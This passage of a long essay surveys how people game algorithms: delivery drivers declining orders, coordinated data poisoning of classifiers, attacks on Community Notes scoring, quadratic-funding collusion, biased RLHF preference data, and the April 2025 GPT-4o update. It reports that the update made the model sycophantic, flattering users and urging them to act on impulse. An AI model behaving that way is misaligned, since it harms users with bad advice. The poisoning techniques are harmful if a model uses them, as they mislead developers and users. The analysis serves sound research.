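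The campaign that Sigg and colleagues studied most closely began on DoorDash, the largest food delivery service in the United States. Two Pennsylvania drivers, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, noticed that when one driver declined a delivery, the app offered it to another for slightly more money. In October 2019 they started a Facebook group called #DeclineNow, which urged drivers to reject any order paying less than $7. Bloomberg News reported that the company's minimum was $3 and that the group had 40,000 members (*DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay*, 2021).

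Some of these refusals were sincere. According to a report by the labour group Working Washington, nearly a third of DoorDash orders lost the driver money after basic expenses, and a driver who declines one of those is avoiding a loss. A driver who would accept $5 but declines it to push up the next offer is misreporting, like the user who skips a video she would enjoy. Unlike her, he gains only if other drivers do the same for him, because the higher offer goes to someone else.

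Members of #DeclineNow said they had raised pay across the country, but Bloomberg News found no reliable way to measure the effect. The best-known figures come from an informal comparison by drivers, described in VICE's *Organized DoorDash Drivers’ #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay*. Drivers who accepted every order earned $12.41 an hour before expenses, and those who declined selectively earned $21.15. Sigg and colleagues cite this as evidence that the strategy works. The comparison suggests that selective drivers earn more, but it doesn't show whether the group raised pay for drivers in general. A selective driver would earn more even if the app never raised an offer, because he would leave the worst orders to others.

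### Why too many drivers weaken the campaign

Sigg and colleagues modeled when drivers profit from declining orders. In their model, an order starts at $4 and costs $3.60 to deliver. The app offers it to an idle driver at random and adds 25 cents each time a driver declines. Members of the group decline until the offer reaches $7, which takes 12 refusals, while other drivers accept at once. A delivery takes half an hour and a new order arrives every minute, so 30 drivers are exactly enough to handle the work.

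With 30 drivers or fewer, at most one driver is idle when an order arrives. If he is a member, the app keeps offering him the same order until the pay reaches $7. Members therefore make $3.40 on each of two deliveries an hour, and non-members make 40 cents, so nobody has a reason to leave the group. But this result depends on the app offering a meal to the same driver 13 times while the customer waits, which seems unlikely.

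When there are more drivers than work, a non-member can profit from other people's refusals. Suppose ten drivers are idle and all are members. Each has a one-in-ten chance of getting the next order at $7, so his expected profit is 34 cents. If one of them secretly accepts anything, he will get the order about 75% of the time, at an average of $5.14. His expected profit rises to $1.15, while the other nine can expect about 10 cents each, which is still more than the 4 cents they would expect if nobody declined anything.

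The defector is then busy for half an hour, which leaves later orders to the members. When there are only slightly more drivers than needed, this can make membership worthwhile. When there are many more, another non-member is usually waiting to take those orders. Sigg and colleagues proved that in their model the campaign always raises drivers' average earnings, but with a large oversupply, members earn less than the non-members who free-ride on them.

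Oversupply is common on such platforms. One cited study found between 200 and 650 ride-hailing drivers for fewer than 75 jobs in a large Asian city. The suggested remedy is for members of the group to work in shifts. If 80 of 100 drivers are members and they divide into four shifts, only 40 drivers are on the road at a time, much closer to the 30 needed. But members then make up half of the active drivers instead of 80%, so more orders go to drivers who will accept a low price. In the simulations, shifts helped if the group was large enough.

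#DeclineNow tried to prevent defection with punishment. Moderators suspended people who questioned the $7 minimum, and one of them told Bloomberg News that she had personally suspended hundreds. Critics objected that a single minimum made no sense across regions with different costs, and some described the group as a place of bullying. The law professor Veena Dubal thought the shaming might be part of whatever success the group had, because it is hard to keep people in line without consequences.

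The forum had no such influence over drivers who had never joined it. Dubal pointed out that DoorDash offered bonuses to new drivers, who did not know about the strategy and would accept low offers. The company also rewarded drivers who accepted at least 70% of orders. On some offers it hid part of the tip, which made it harder for drivers to know which to decline. For a time, drivers used an old version of the app that showed the full amount.

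### Rival groups, careless members and private training

The early theory assumed a single, perfectly disciplined group. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), Karan, Karahalios and colleagues repeated the resume experiment with two groups, each planting its own symbol to promote its own skill. A group's success rate could fall from nearly 100% when it acted alone to about 25% when the other group acted at the same time.

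Groups could interfere with each other even when their symbols and goals differed. In one case, people could tell the two symbols apart, but the software that converts text into units for the model treated them as identical. The groups had therefore unknowingly attached the same mark to two different skills, and one needed nearly twice as many members as the other to succeed. With another pair of symbols, adding a second group made small campaigns more effective. Organisers without access to the model would have had little chance of predicting either result.

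Mistakes within a group can do similar harm. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) simulated members who used the wrong symbol or put the right one in the wrong places. In some cases these errors reduced success from nearly 100% to less than 60%. A group with 0.25% of the resumes and a 10% error rate did better than one with 0.5% and a 40% error rate, even though it had fewer correct resumes (about 56 out of 25,000, compared with 75). The larger group's errors must therefore have done harm beyond wasting some members' effort.

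Their version of the bound subtracts a further term for people whose data differ from the plan, whether careless members or a rival group. The term grows with the number of these people relative to members who follow the plan, with how often their data contain the group's mark, and with how strongly they link that mark to a different label. Members who plant the right mark with the wrong label therefore do the most damage. People whose data never contain the mark do no harm if the classifier is perfect.

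Small groups are the most vulnerable to such conflicts. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) finds that a small group loses its guarantee of success once the conflict it faces, weighted by the size of its rivals, comes close to the strength of its own signal. The framework also can't yet guarantee success for allied groups that are too small separately but large enough together. An earlier theoretical paper, *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025), lists as an open question what critical mass means when there are several groups.

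A platform's privacy measures can also hinder a group. Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that no single person's data can affect the result much. Under a strict setting, one person might be able to multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1.1. If training had a 1% chance of producing a system that recommends a certain song, one fan could raise that chance to at most 1.1%, and ten fans could raise it to at most about 2.6%. The guarantee is meant to protect individuals rather than to stop groups, so it sets no useful limit for 50 fans. However, the noise also makes it harder to learn the rare patterns that small groups depend on.

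### Leverage or manipulation

In October 2024, Londoners on the discussion site Reddit began posting lavish praise of Angus Steakhouse, a restaurant chain many of them considered a tourist trap. They hoped search engines and AI-generated answers would repeat the praise and send tourists there, leaving the locals' favourites less crowded. The chain already had many genuine reviews, so the new posts might hardly have changed a model trained on all the reviews and posts. A search tool that summarises a handful of recent posts is much easier to manipulate, because a few people can write most of them.

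Researchers who study collective action mostly see it as a source of power for people who have little. Hardt and colleagues describe a group's members as legitimately pursuing their own interests against a firm whose goals differ from theirs. Computer security research usually calls such people "attackers" and the company's engineers "defenders". Karan, Karahalios and colleagues object that these words imply the system is good for everyone and worth defending. On this view, a driver who can't negotiate his pay or see how the app sets it is entitled to use the only control the app gives him.

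The same researchers also make much of the case against coordinating data in this way. Vincent, Li and colleagues call data poisoning inherently deceptive and warn that it may break computer fraud laws. They point out that false data could damage systems that block hate speech or support medical decisions, and that hate groups have already exploited search terms that return few other results. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* likewise calls coordinated data editing "dual use".

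Whether these tactics are defensible depends largely on whom they harm. DoorDash said that drivers were always free to reject orders, and declining one doesn't deceive the customer, though it may delay the meal. The resume strategy is harder to defend outside an experiment, because an employer could interview someone with no database experience for a database administrator job while an honest applicant loses the chance. The Londoners had a grievance about crowds, but they tried to solve it by deceiving visitors who were only looking for somewhere to eat.

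The playlist strategy seems fairly harmless when fans use it for an unknown musician. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that famous artists, or one person who controls many playlists, could use it too. A company that finds the same new song in 250 playlists can't tell from the playlists alone whether 250 fans added it or one promoter with 250 accounts did.

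## Counting methods that resist organised blocs, 2020–2026

SumUp and the influence limiter were built to contain fake accounts, so 250 real fans with ordinary friends and honest rating histories could get past both. Newer counting rules try to limit what such a group can achieve. Some use bridging, which gives more weight to agreement among people who usually disagree. Others cap how far any one person can move a result.

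The largest bridging system is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to all users only if its ratings pass a test, an early version of which required 84% of them to be favourable. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), which uses the project's original name, cites research that had found this rule vulnerable to coordinated abuse. Twitter switched to bridging on 28 February 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026).

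### How Community Notes scores a note

The algorithm counts a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. It then tries to predict every rating from four parts:

predicted rating = μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>u</sub>f<sub>n</sub>

The general level, μ, reflects how generous raters are overall. The rater term, i<sub>u</sub>, is higher for more lenient raters. The last part multiplies the rater's viewpoint, f<sub>u</sub>, by the note's viewpoint, f<sub>n</sub>. Viewpoints can be positive or negative, so the product raises the prediction when rater and note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note term, i<sub>n</sub>, is the approval that the other parts don't account for.

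The algorithm estimates viewpoints from the ratings, without being told who is left-wing or right-wing. It picks the values that best fit all the ratings, so raters who judge the same notes alike get similar viewpoints. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*, found that these viewpoints closely match party politics in the United States. About 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and about 95% of those on posts by Democrats fell on the other.

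X shows a note if its note term is at least 0.40, its viewpoint lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and it meets some smaller conditions. Suppose left-wing raters have a viewpoint of 1, right-wing raters have a viewpoint of −1, and none is unusually lenient or harsh. The general level is 0.17, the value Truong, Wu and colleagues got by running the algorithm on X's full data (*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, 2025).

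If 100 left-wing raters call a note helpful, the note term and the viewpoint together must account for the remaining 0.83 of each rating. The algorithm penalises large values, and it penalises the note term (0.15 times its square) five times as heavily as the viewpoint (0.03 times its square). The total penalty is therefore smallest when the viewpoint accounts for five times as much of the rating as the note term, which leaves the note term at only 0.14, whether there are 100 left-wing raters or a million.

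If ten raters from each side call a note helpful, viewpoint can't explain their agreement, because any viewpoint value that fitted one side's ratings better would fit the other's worse. The model therefore attributes nearly all of the agreement to the note term.

| Ratings | Note term | Note's viewpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 helpful, all from the left | 0.14 | 0.69 | Hidden |
| 100 helpful from the left, 10 not helpful from the right | 0.33 | 0.50 | Hidden |
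| 10 helpful from the left, 10 helpful from the right | 0.82 | 0 | Shown |

The note in the middle row has 91% favourable ratings, so it would have passed the old 84% rule.

The protection depends on the bloc's members having a recognisable viewpoint. If their earlier ratings had placed them at 0.1 instead of 1, their 100 votes would give the note a term of 0.79 and a viewpoint of 0.40, and X would show the note. A group willing to wait could try to build up such a record before it acted.

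### Accurate notes that few people see

The notes that X displays seem to be good. Wojcik and colleagues found in survey experiments that people of different political views considered them helpful, and that Twitter users who saw them were less likely to share the annotated posts. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own engineers, cites a finding that 97% of a set of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Good sources on that subject are easy to find, so the figure may not hold for breaking news.

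Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that X had shown only 12% of the notes calling a post misleading. It had rejected 3%, and the other 85% remained undecided. The share shown depended heavily on the subject. In the United States, it was 39% for notes about scams but only 6% for notes about presidential candidates and parties.

A note can remain undecided because too few people have rated it. According to Miller and colleagues, 54% of undecided notes have fewer than ten ratings, in practice the minimum for being shown. But some well-supported notes fail because raters disagree. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, describes a rumour that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement all disputed it. People and AI programs submitted notes, but none passed.

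Delay also limits the notes' effect. Truong and colleagues cite an average wait of 26 hours before a successful note appears. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which posts got about 50% fewer reposts when a note arrived within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer when it took about 48 hours.

### Blocking a note

A one-sided bloc can't get a note shown, but it may be able to get one hidden. In the example, the note with ten supporters on each side would disappear if about 60 right-wing raters called it unhelpful. A bloc with members on both sides would need only 16, eight from each. A bloc that rejects every note would need more raters, because the algorithm discounts ratings from people who are consistently harsh.

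Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* documents a small organised campaign during Britain's 2024 general election. Five accounts defended 84 tweets by the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and others in his party. They voted against 97% of the corrective notes on these tweets and wrote their own notes saying no correction was needed. An unusually high share of the visible notes then disappeared. Other Conservative supporters may have voted the same way without belonging to the group, so the five accounts may not have caused all the disappearances.

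Truong and colleagues tested larger attacks by running X's published code on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters. When about 20% of raters voted against every good note from one side, none of that side's good notes appeared, while the other side's were unaffected. When raters were polarised and rated mostly their own side's notes or mostly the other side's, as few as 5% of them could suppress 90% of the notes they targeted.

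X has a filter that removes raters whose votes match the final verdict less than two-thirds of the time. In the simulations, it caught most saboteurs while they were rare. Once saboteurs who attacked all good notes made up about 12% of raters, their votes changed the verdicts and so began to look accurate. Even with no saboteurs, the simulated system hid 30–40% of good notes. These figures depend on invented raters. On X itself, 5% of contributors would be tens of thousands of people, but an attacker only needs to outnumber the people who rate a particular note.

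*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes giving more weight to raters whose votes respond to a note's quality, which would weaken simple attacks.

### AI writes most of the notes that appear

X has accepted notes written by AI since September 2025. In June 2026 its own program, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown. DiResta (2026) reports in *Briefing* that by September the six accounts that use the program were writing 55% of the notes shown. She and her co-authors point out that a system meant to take fact-checking away from the company now relies on the company for most of its published text.

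People still decide which notes appear, and the AI writers' notes go through the same test. About 9% of notes from X's AI writer pass, a rate similar to that of other leading AI writers. In a field test of a different AI writer, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that 13% of its notes were shown, compared with 18% of human ones, although the AI's notes were submitted later and so collected fewer ratings. X's writer has the advantage of volume, drafting about 240,000 notes in June to get about 3,600 shown.

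The program uses past ratings to predict which notes people will approve. It also deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time but gives a few early raters more power over those notes. X also allows AI writers with a 20% success rate to submit 500 notes a day, compared with 50 for those at 10%. This favours notes about scams, which are more likely to succeed, over notes about elections.

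### Tournesol's cap on each voter

Tournesol, a site where volunteers judge which YouTube videos deserve to be recommended, takes a different approach. It limits each person's influence without trying to work out anyone's viewpoint. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) describes the formula, which chooses the score z that makes this sum as small as possible:

z²/(2L) + Σ|z − θ<sub>n</sub>|

Here θ<sub>n</sub> is the score that voter n gives the video. The second part of the sum alone would produce the median, but the first part pulls the result towards zero, with a strength set by L. The paper proves that no single voter can move the score by more than L.

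If L is 0.1 and only one person rates a video, giving it a 5, its score is 0.1. A rating of 50 would produce the same score. The formula is in effect one of Moulin's strategyproof medians, with the phantom votes spread around zero.

When few people vote, the cap can keep a score well below the ratings they gave. If 20 people all sincerely give a video a 5, its score is only 2, and it takes 50 of them to reach 5. Raising L to 1 would cut that number to five, but a single account could then move a score by a whole point.

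A bloc can still add its members' influence together. Twenty organised fans can raise a video that nobody else has rated to 2, just as twenty sincere viewers can. They would not change the score of a video that 100 other people had already rated 0, whereas under a mean their fives would raise it to 0.83. The formula therefore protects popular videos much better than obscure ones.

### Quadratic funding and friends who donate together

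Quadratic funding uses small donations as votes on how to spend a sponsor's money. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) introduced the rule, under which a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the project gets 100², or $10,000, of which $9,900 is subsidy, whereas a single donation of $100 brings no subsidy.

Quadratic funding rewards broad support, but it also rewards faking that support. Someone with $100 could open 100 accounts, give $1 from each and collect a $9,900 subsidy. Gitcoin, a platform that has used the rule to fund open-source software, usually has a fixed pool of $50,000 to $200,000 per round, according to *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025). Any subsidy a cheat collects therefore leaves less for honest projects.

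Real people can also collude to exploit quadratic funding. If two developers each give $100 to their own project, each project gets $100. If each instead gives $50 to both projects, each project gets $200. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) calls this reciprocal backing and shows that it is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer who accepts the other's $50 but gives all $100 to his own project gets $291 for it, while the other project gets $50. That temptation should discourage such deals, but Gitcoin projects can return every round, so they can punish a partner who breaks the deal. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) finds a similar weakness in quadratic voting, where two people who trade support can each increase their voting power by about 41%.

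Gitcoin has tried reducing the subsidy for donors whose giving is correlated. The subsidy can be divided among pairs of donors, so a formula can discount the pairs who usually support the same projects. If 100 donors give $1 each, there are 4,950 pairs, and each pair adds $2, for a total of $9,900. If the donors were a bloc and the discount cut every pair's amount by 90%, they would draw $990, while 100 strangers with nothing else in common would still draw the full amount. Like Community Notes, such a formula gives more weight to agreement between people who don't usually agree.

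Members of a real community also tend to support the same projects, so the discount treats neighbours who all value a local library similarly to colluders. Colluders can also appear independent by giving a little to unrelated projects. The rule's inventors anticipated the difficulty and described a "tension between community building and collusion deterrence".

### Proving that an account belongs to one person

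All these rules work better if each person has only one account. Gitcoin asked donors to link social media accounts and pay tokens, but this only makes extra identities more expensive. Proof of personhood aims to show that an account belongs to a unique human, ideally without revealing which one.

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose that a trusted issuer, such as a government, give each person at most one digital credential. The holder can use it to prove to a website that they are a real person. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else, lets the site check this without learning the holder's name. The site can also recognise a second attempt to register with the same credential, but two sites can't discover that they share a user by comparing records. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) notes that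 some existing schemes scan people's irises to make sure that nobody enrols twice.

This supplies the trusted authority that Douceur thought a network needed, but the credential shows only that a person enrolled, not who is using it now. If people rented out their credentials for $5 each, someone could spend $600 to rent 100 and donate $1 through each, and collect up to $9,900 in quadratic funding. Issuers can make renting harder by periodically asking holders to prove their identity again. A person might also get credentials from several issuers.

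A credential also doesn't show whether its holder is acting alone. The Indian volunteers who posted ready-made tweets would all have qualified for one. *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024) makes the same point about Gitcoin, where people could still collude even if each had exactly one account.

Critics worry that these credentials would create a register of the population and help governments or companies track what people do online. Supporters reply that the cryptography keeps the issuer from learning where someone uses a credential, and that a site learns less than it would from a phone number or a passport scan. This is a good answer to the fear of tracking by websites if the system is built as described, but a weaker one to worries about enrolment, where the issuer still has to examine a document or an eye. It also does nothing for people who can't or won't enrol and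 may lose their vote.

### Whether minorities lose their voice

A rule that rewards broad agreement could silence people with unusual views. The smaller of two political sides is better off on Community Notes than under majority voting, since ten opponents in the example can stop a note with 100 supporters. The risk is greater for people whose disagreements don't follow the main political divide.

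Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that adding a second scale of viewpoints improved its predictions of ratings not used to fit it. They interpret this scale, which was largely independent of left and right, as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that hardly divided left from right, X had published 72% of those that divided people least on the second scale and 12% of those that divided them most. The current model scores a note that divides people on the second scale as less helpful and does not show that one group strongly supports it. Adding the scale would make that support visible, but it would not raise the note term, so X would still have to decide whether to publish the note.

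Notes in less common languages can also go unpublished because too few people rate them. X published 7.8% of notes in Greek, compared with 10.9% of all notes. Andreou and Sirivianos estimate that the Greek figure would be 11.7% if those notes received as many ratings as others, so disagreement among raters doesn't explain the gap. Tournesol's cap has a similar effect on any video with a small audience.

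The clearest evidence that Community Notes changes what raters in the minority report concerns a rule added in September 2022. The rule raises a contributor's score when their ratings match a note's final verdict, lowers it when they don't, and requires newcomers to reach a minimum score before they can write notes. A rater who disagrees with the likely verdict can therefore gain by misreporting.

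Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the smaller side's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2% after the change. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after it, the correlation between how well a note matched their viewpoints and how they rated it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Established raters shifted more than newcomers, which fits the idea that they were adapting to the rule. But Elon Musk took over Twitter that October and the programme was growing fast, so the rule may not explain the whole shift. Some raters may also have become less partisan, which is what the designers wanted.

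Alimohammadi and colleagues propose judging raters by how predictable their ratings are, given their usual leniency and viewpoint, rather than by whether they agree with the verdict. A rater who consistently dissents would keep their influence. In tests on X's data, this method predicted unseen ratings better than the existing one, but nobody has yet tried it on raters who know they are being scored this way.

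## Ratings, votes and protests aimed at chatbots, 2022–2026

AI companies use people's ratings to train their chatbots, so a bad rating can change the chatbot itself, whereas a bad review on Airbnb changes what future guests know about a host. A chatbot user may therefore misreport to influence the answers that she, or everyone, gets later.

### From a choice between two answers to a trained chatbot

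The best-known way to train a chatbot on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The company uses many such choices to train a reward model, a program that can score any answer. The chatbot then answers new prompts, the reward model scores those answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

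A common formula turns the choices into scores. If the reward model gives answer A a score of r<sub>A</sub> and answer B a score of r<sub>B</sub>, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

Suppose 73 out of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B. The formula fits their choices best when A scores about one point more than B. If ten of the 73 falsely choose B because it recommends their employer's product, the gap shrinks to about half a point. Their false choices can also change the scores of answers that nobody has compared, since the reward model scores those using what it learned from the choices people made.

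Companies can also skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on comparisons, or on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to single answers. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues point out in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) that companies collect feedback from ordinary users as well as paid annotators, and periodically update their models with it. Researchers have begun to design training methods that give people no reason to misreport, but the usual methods treat each judgement as if it were honest.

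### What paid annotators are rewarded for

Paid annotators may never use the chatbot they help to train, so they have less reason than users to care how it answers. They do care about their pay and getting more work. Their incentive to report honestly therefore depends on how the company pays them and checks what they submit.

Suppose a company pays 50 cents per comparison. An annotator who spends two minutes reading both answers carefully earns $15 an hour. One who glances at them and picks the longer answer every 30 seconds earns $60. The hasty annotator isn't misreporting, because she has formed no view, but her choices will train the reward model to favor long answers.

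The company could discourage this by paying a bonus for each choice that matches what most other annotators chose. But that would give careful annotators a reason to misreport. An annotator who prefers A but thinks there is a 70% chance that most of her colleagues will pick B can raise her chance of the bonus from 30% to 70% by choosing B. Contributors to Community Notes faced a similar incentive once X began scoring them on whether they matched the final verdict. The company could instead compare annotators' choices with an expert's, which would reward them for predicting the expert. That works well when the company wants the expert's opinion, but not when it wants to know how people's opinions differ.

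Researchers have more control over raters' incentives when they hire known annotators than when they rely on open voting, according to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), but hired annotators' ratings may be a poorer guide to ordinary use. The paper cites a finding that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, rated generated text very differently than school teachers did. Pay and the teachers' expertise might each explain some of the difference.

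### Refusing money to teach an AI

The most direct evidence that people act differently when they know they are training an AI comes from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide $10, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer, but many people reject low ones.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, asked 213 people to accept or reject 24 offers of $1 to $6, half from an AI and half from other people. About half of the participants learned that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. A webcam icon and a line of text reminded them of this in every round. These participants rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the control group, but the two groups treated higher offers the same way.

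Rejecting an offer cost participants very little. Each received a bonus of 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 cost 15 cents if that round was chosen, and about 0.6 cents on average. Rejecting offers might also earn them more later, because the later session would pay 15%. If the AI learned to offer $5 instead of $2, a participant would get another 45 cents.

Treiman and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 335 people, to test whether participants were trying to increase their own future earnings. One group expected to face the AI it trained, while another knew that only other people would. Both groups rejected unfair offers at about the same rate, and more often than the control group. Self-interest therefore doesn't seem to explain the effect, though people who trained an AI for strangers may have hoped that strangers were doing the same for them.

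Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, reported the same pattern across five experiments. In one, they removed the webcam icon in case feeling watched was making participants behave well, but the effect remained, according to Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*. When participants returned two or three days later and played again, knowing that their choices would not train an AI, those who had trained one before still rejected more unfair offers.

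Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit. The first session took only about five minutes, which seems a short time to form one, and participants may instead have wanted to be consistent. Either way, the later refusals could no longer train an AI, so they weren't strategic. A developer comparing how people act when training an AI with how they normally act might find that the training had already changed their normal behaviour.

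### Misreporting, teaching or instinct

The experiments show that people changed their choices, but not why. Treiman and colleagues did not ask participants about their motives. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool said that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". The experiment might just have brought out their natural dislike of unfair offers.

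The team tested this in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) by reversing the AI's role. The AI would learn how to respond to offers, and people would make offers to it in a later session. A participant who expected to face this AI and wanted as much money as possible should have accepted low offers. By accepting $2, she would earn $2 now and teach the AI to accept $2, so she could keep $8 for herself later. Rejecting the offer would cost her money in both sessions.

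Across three experiments, participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on calculation. That is consistent with earlier research on the game. *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* reports that, among 306 people who each responded to 20 offers, those who did better on a test of reflective thinking accepted more of them. But someone could also decide after careful thought that an AI should refuse unfair offers, even if that meant earning less. The experiments are stronger evidence against a plan to make the most money than against a plan to make AI fairer.

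Whether these refusals count as misreporting depends on what the developer takes them to mean. A person can think that $2 out of $10 is unfair and still accept it, because $2 is better than nothing. If she rejects it to teach an AI, she isn't acting as she usually would, but her choice may better reflect what she thinks is fair. It misleads a developer who wants to predict how people normally play, but may be more informative to one who wants to know what people consider fair.

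Treiman gave the St. Louis Post-Dispatch a similar example about self-driving cars, in the article Government Technology republished. People who knew they were training a car might drive especially carefully, and the car would learn to stop at every yellow light. In a city where most people drive through short yellow lights, stopping could be more dangerous than driving through. The developer would have a sincere record of how people think they should drive, but would also need data on how they actually drive.

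When a chatbot company asks which of two answers is better, it is asking for a judgement, so an annotator who considers what the chatbot ought to learn is arguably doing what the company wants. She misreports only if she picks the answer she thinks is worse. Data that people produce while doing something else, such as how long they talk to a chatbot, are harder to interpret. Like the listeners in the music-player experiment, people may change their behaviour once they know a system is learning from it.

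The ultimatum game is also much simpler than rating a chatbot. People largely agree on what counts as a fair offer, and the participants gave up only cents. Treiman and colleagues cite research in which people accepted more unfair offers when more money was at stake. Participants also didn't know how the AI would learn from their choices. If they had known it would learn to earn as much as possible for itself, they might have punished low offers even more.

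### Honest thumbs and a flattering chatbot

People can also mislead a chatbot's developers with honest feedback. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model for most users, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing its release, and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

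OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how that could happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.8. If the total score is weighted 70% to the main signal and 30% to the thumbs ratings, the frank answer wins 0.57 to 0.52. If the two are weighted equally, the flattering answer wins 0.60 to 0.55.

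These users gave honest ratings. A woman who has quarrelled with a friend may like a chatbot's answer because it takes her side, and give it a thumbs-up. She may find out only weeks later that the advice was bad, when nobody is asking her to rate it. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A strategyproof formula would not have helped, because it only removes people's reasons to lie.

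OpenAI's checks before the release had the same weakness as the training. The company tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the chatbot. These users seemed to like the update, so OpenAI released it, even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It later said the release was the wrong decision and promised to add such tests and to block future releases over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when the user data looked good.

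The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have been only a small part of the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company did not report how the updated model would have behaved without the ratings.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o. Many users were strongly attached to the model, and when the company launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with no transition period. Users protested on social media under the hashtag #Keep4o. On 8 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring the model back for paying subscribers (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*).

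*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, including 6% that did both. Some users objected most to losing the choice. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

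The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each, so they don't show how common these views were among ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users. Lai also warns that people may exaggerate their grief or anger in public. But the protesters said openly what they wanted, so OpenAI could weigh their demands knowing where they came from. It could not have done so if the same people had instead given GPT-5's good answers a thumbs-down to try to get the old model back.

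Altman's promise that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support" GPT-4o gave the model's supporters a reason to misreport. A user could help keep the model available by sending it messages she had no other reason to send, much as music fans leave a song playing on a muted phone.

There is little sign that users inflated their use of GPT-4o to keep it available. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI is taking GPT-4o away from me despite promising they wouldn't*, one user noted that the model's future depended on how much people used it and explained how to find it in the settings. That advice would help people who missed GPT-4o to use it, and the usage count was meant to measure that kind of use. Press coverage of the later campaign describes petitions, mass messages during a live broadcast and attempts to build home-made replacements. However, outsiders would have trouble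 spotting inflated use because only OpenAI can see the records.

Inflating the count of daily GPT-4o users would also have achieved little. In January 2026 OpenAI said it would retire the model on 13 February, since only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that this could mean about 100,000 people. A petition to restore the model had almost 21,000 signatures soon after OpenAI switched it off, according to TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* (2026). Even if every signatory had become a new daily user, the share would have risen only to about 0.12%.

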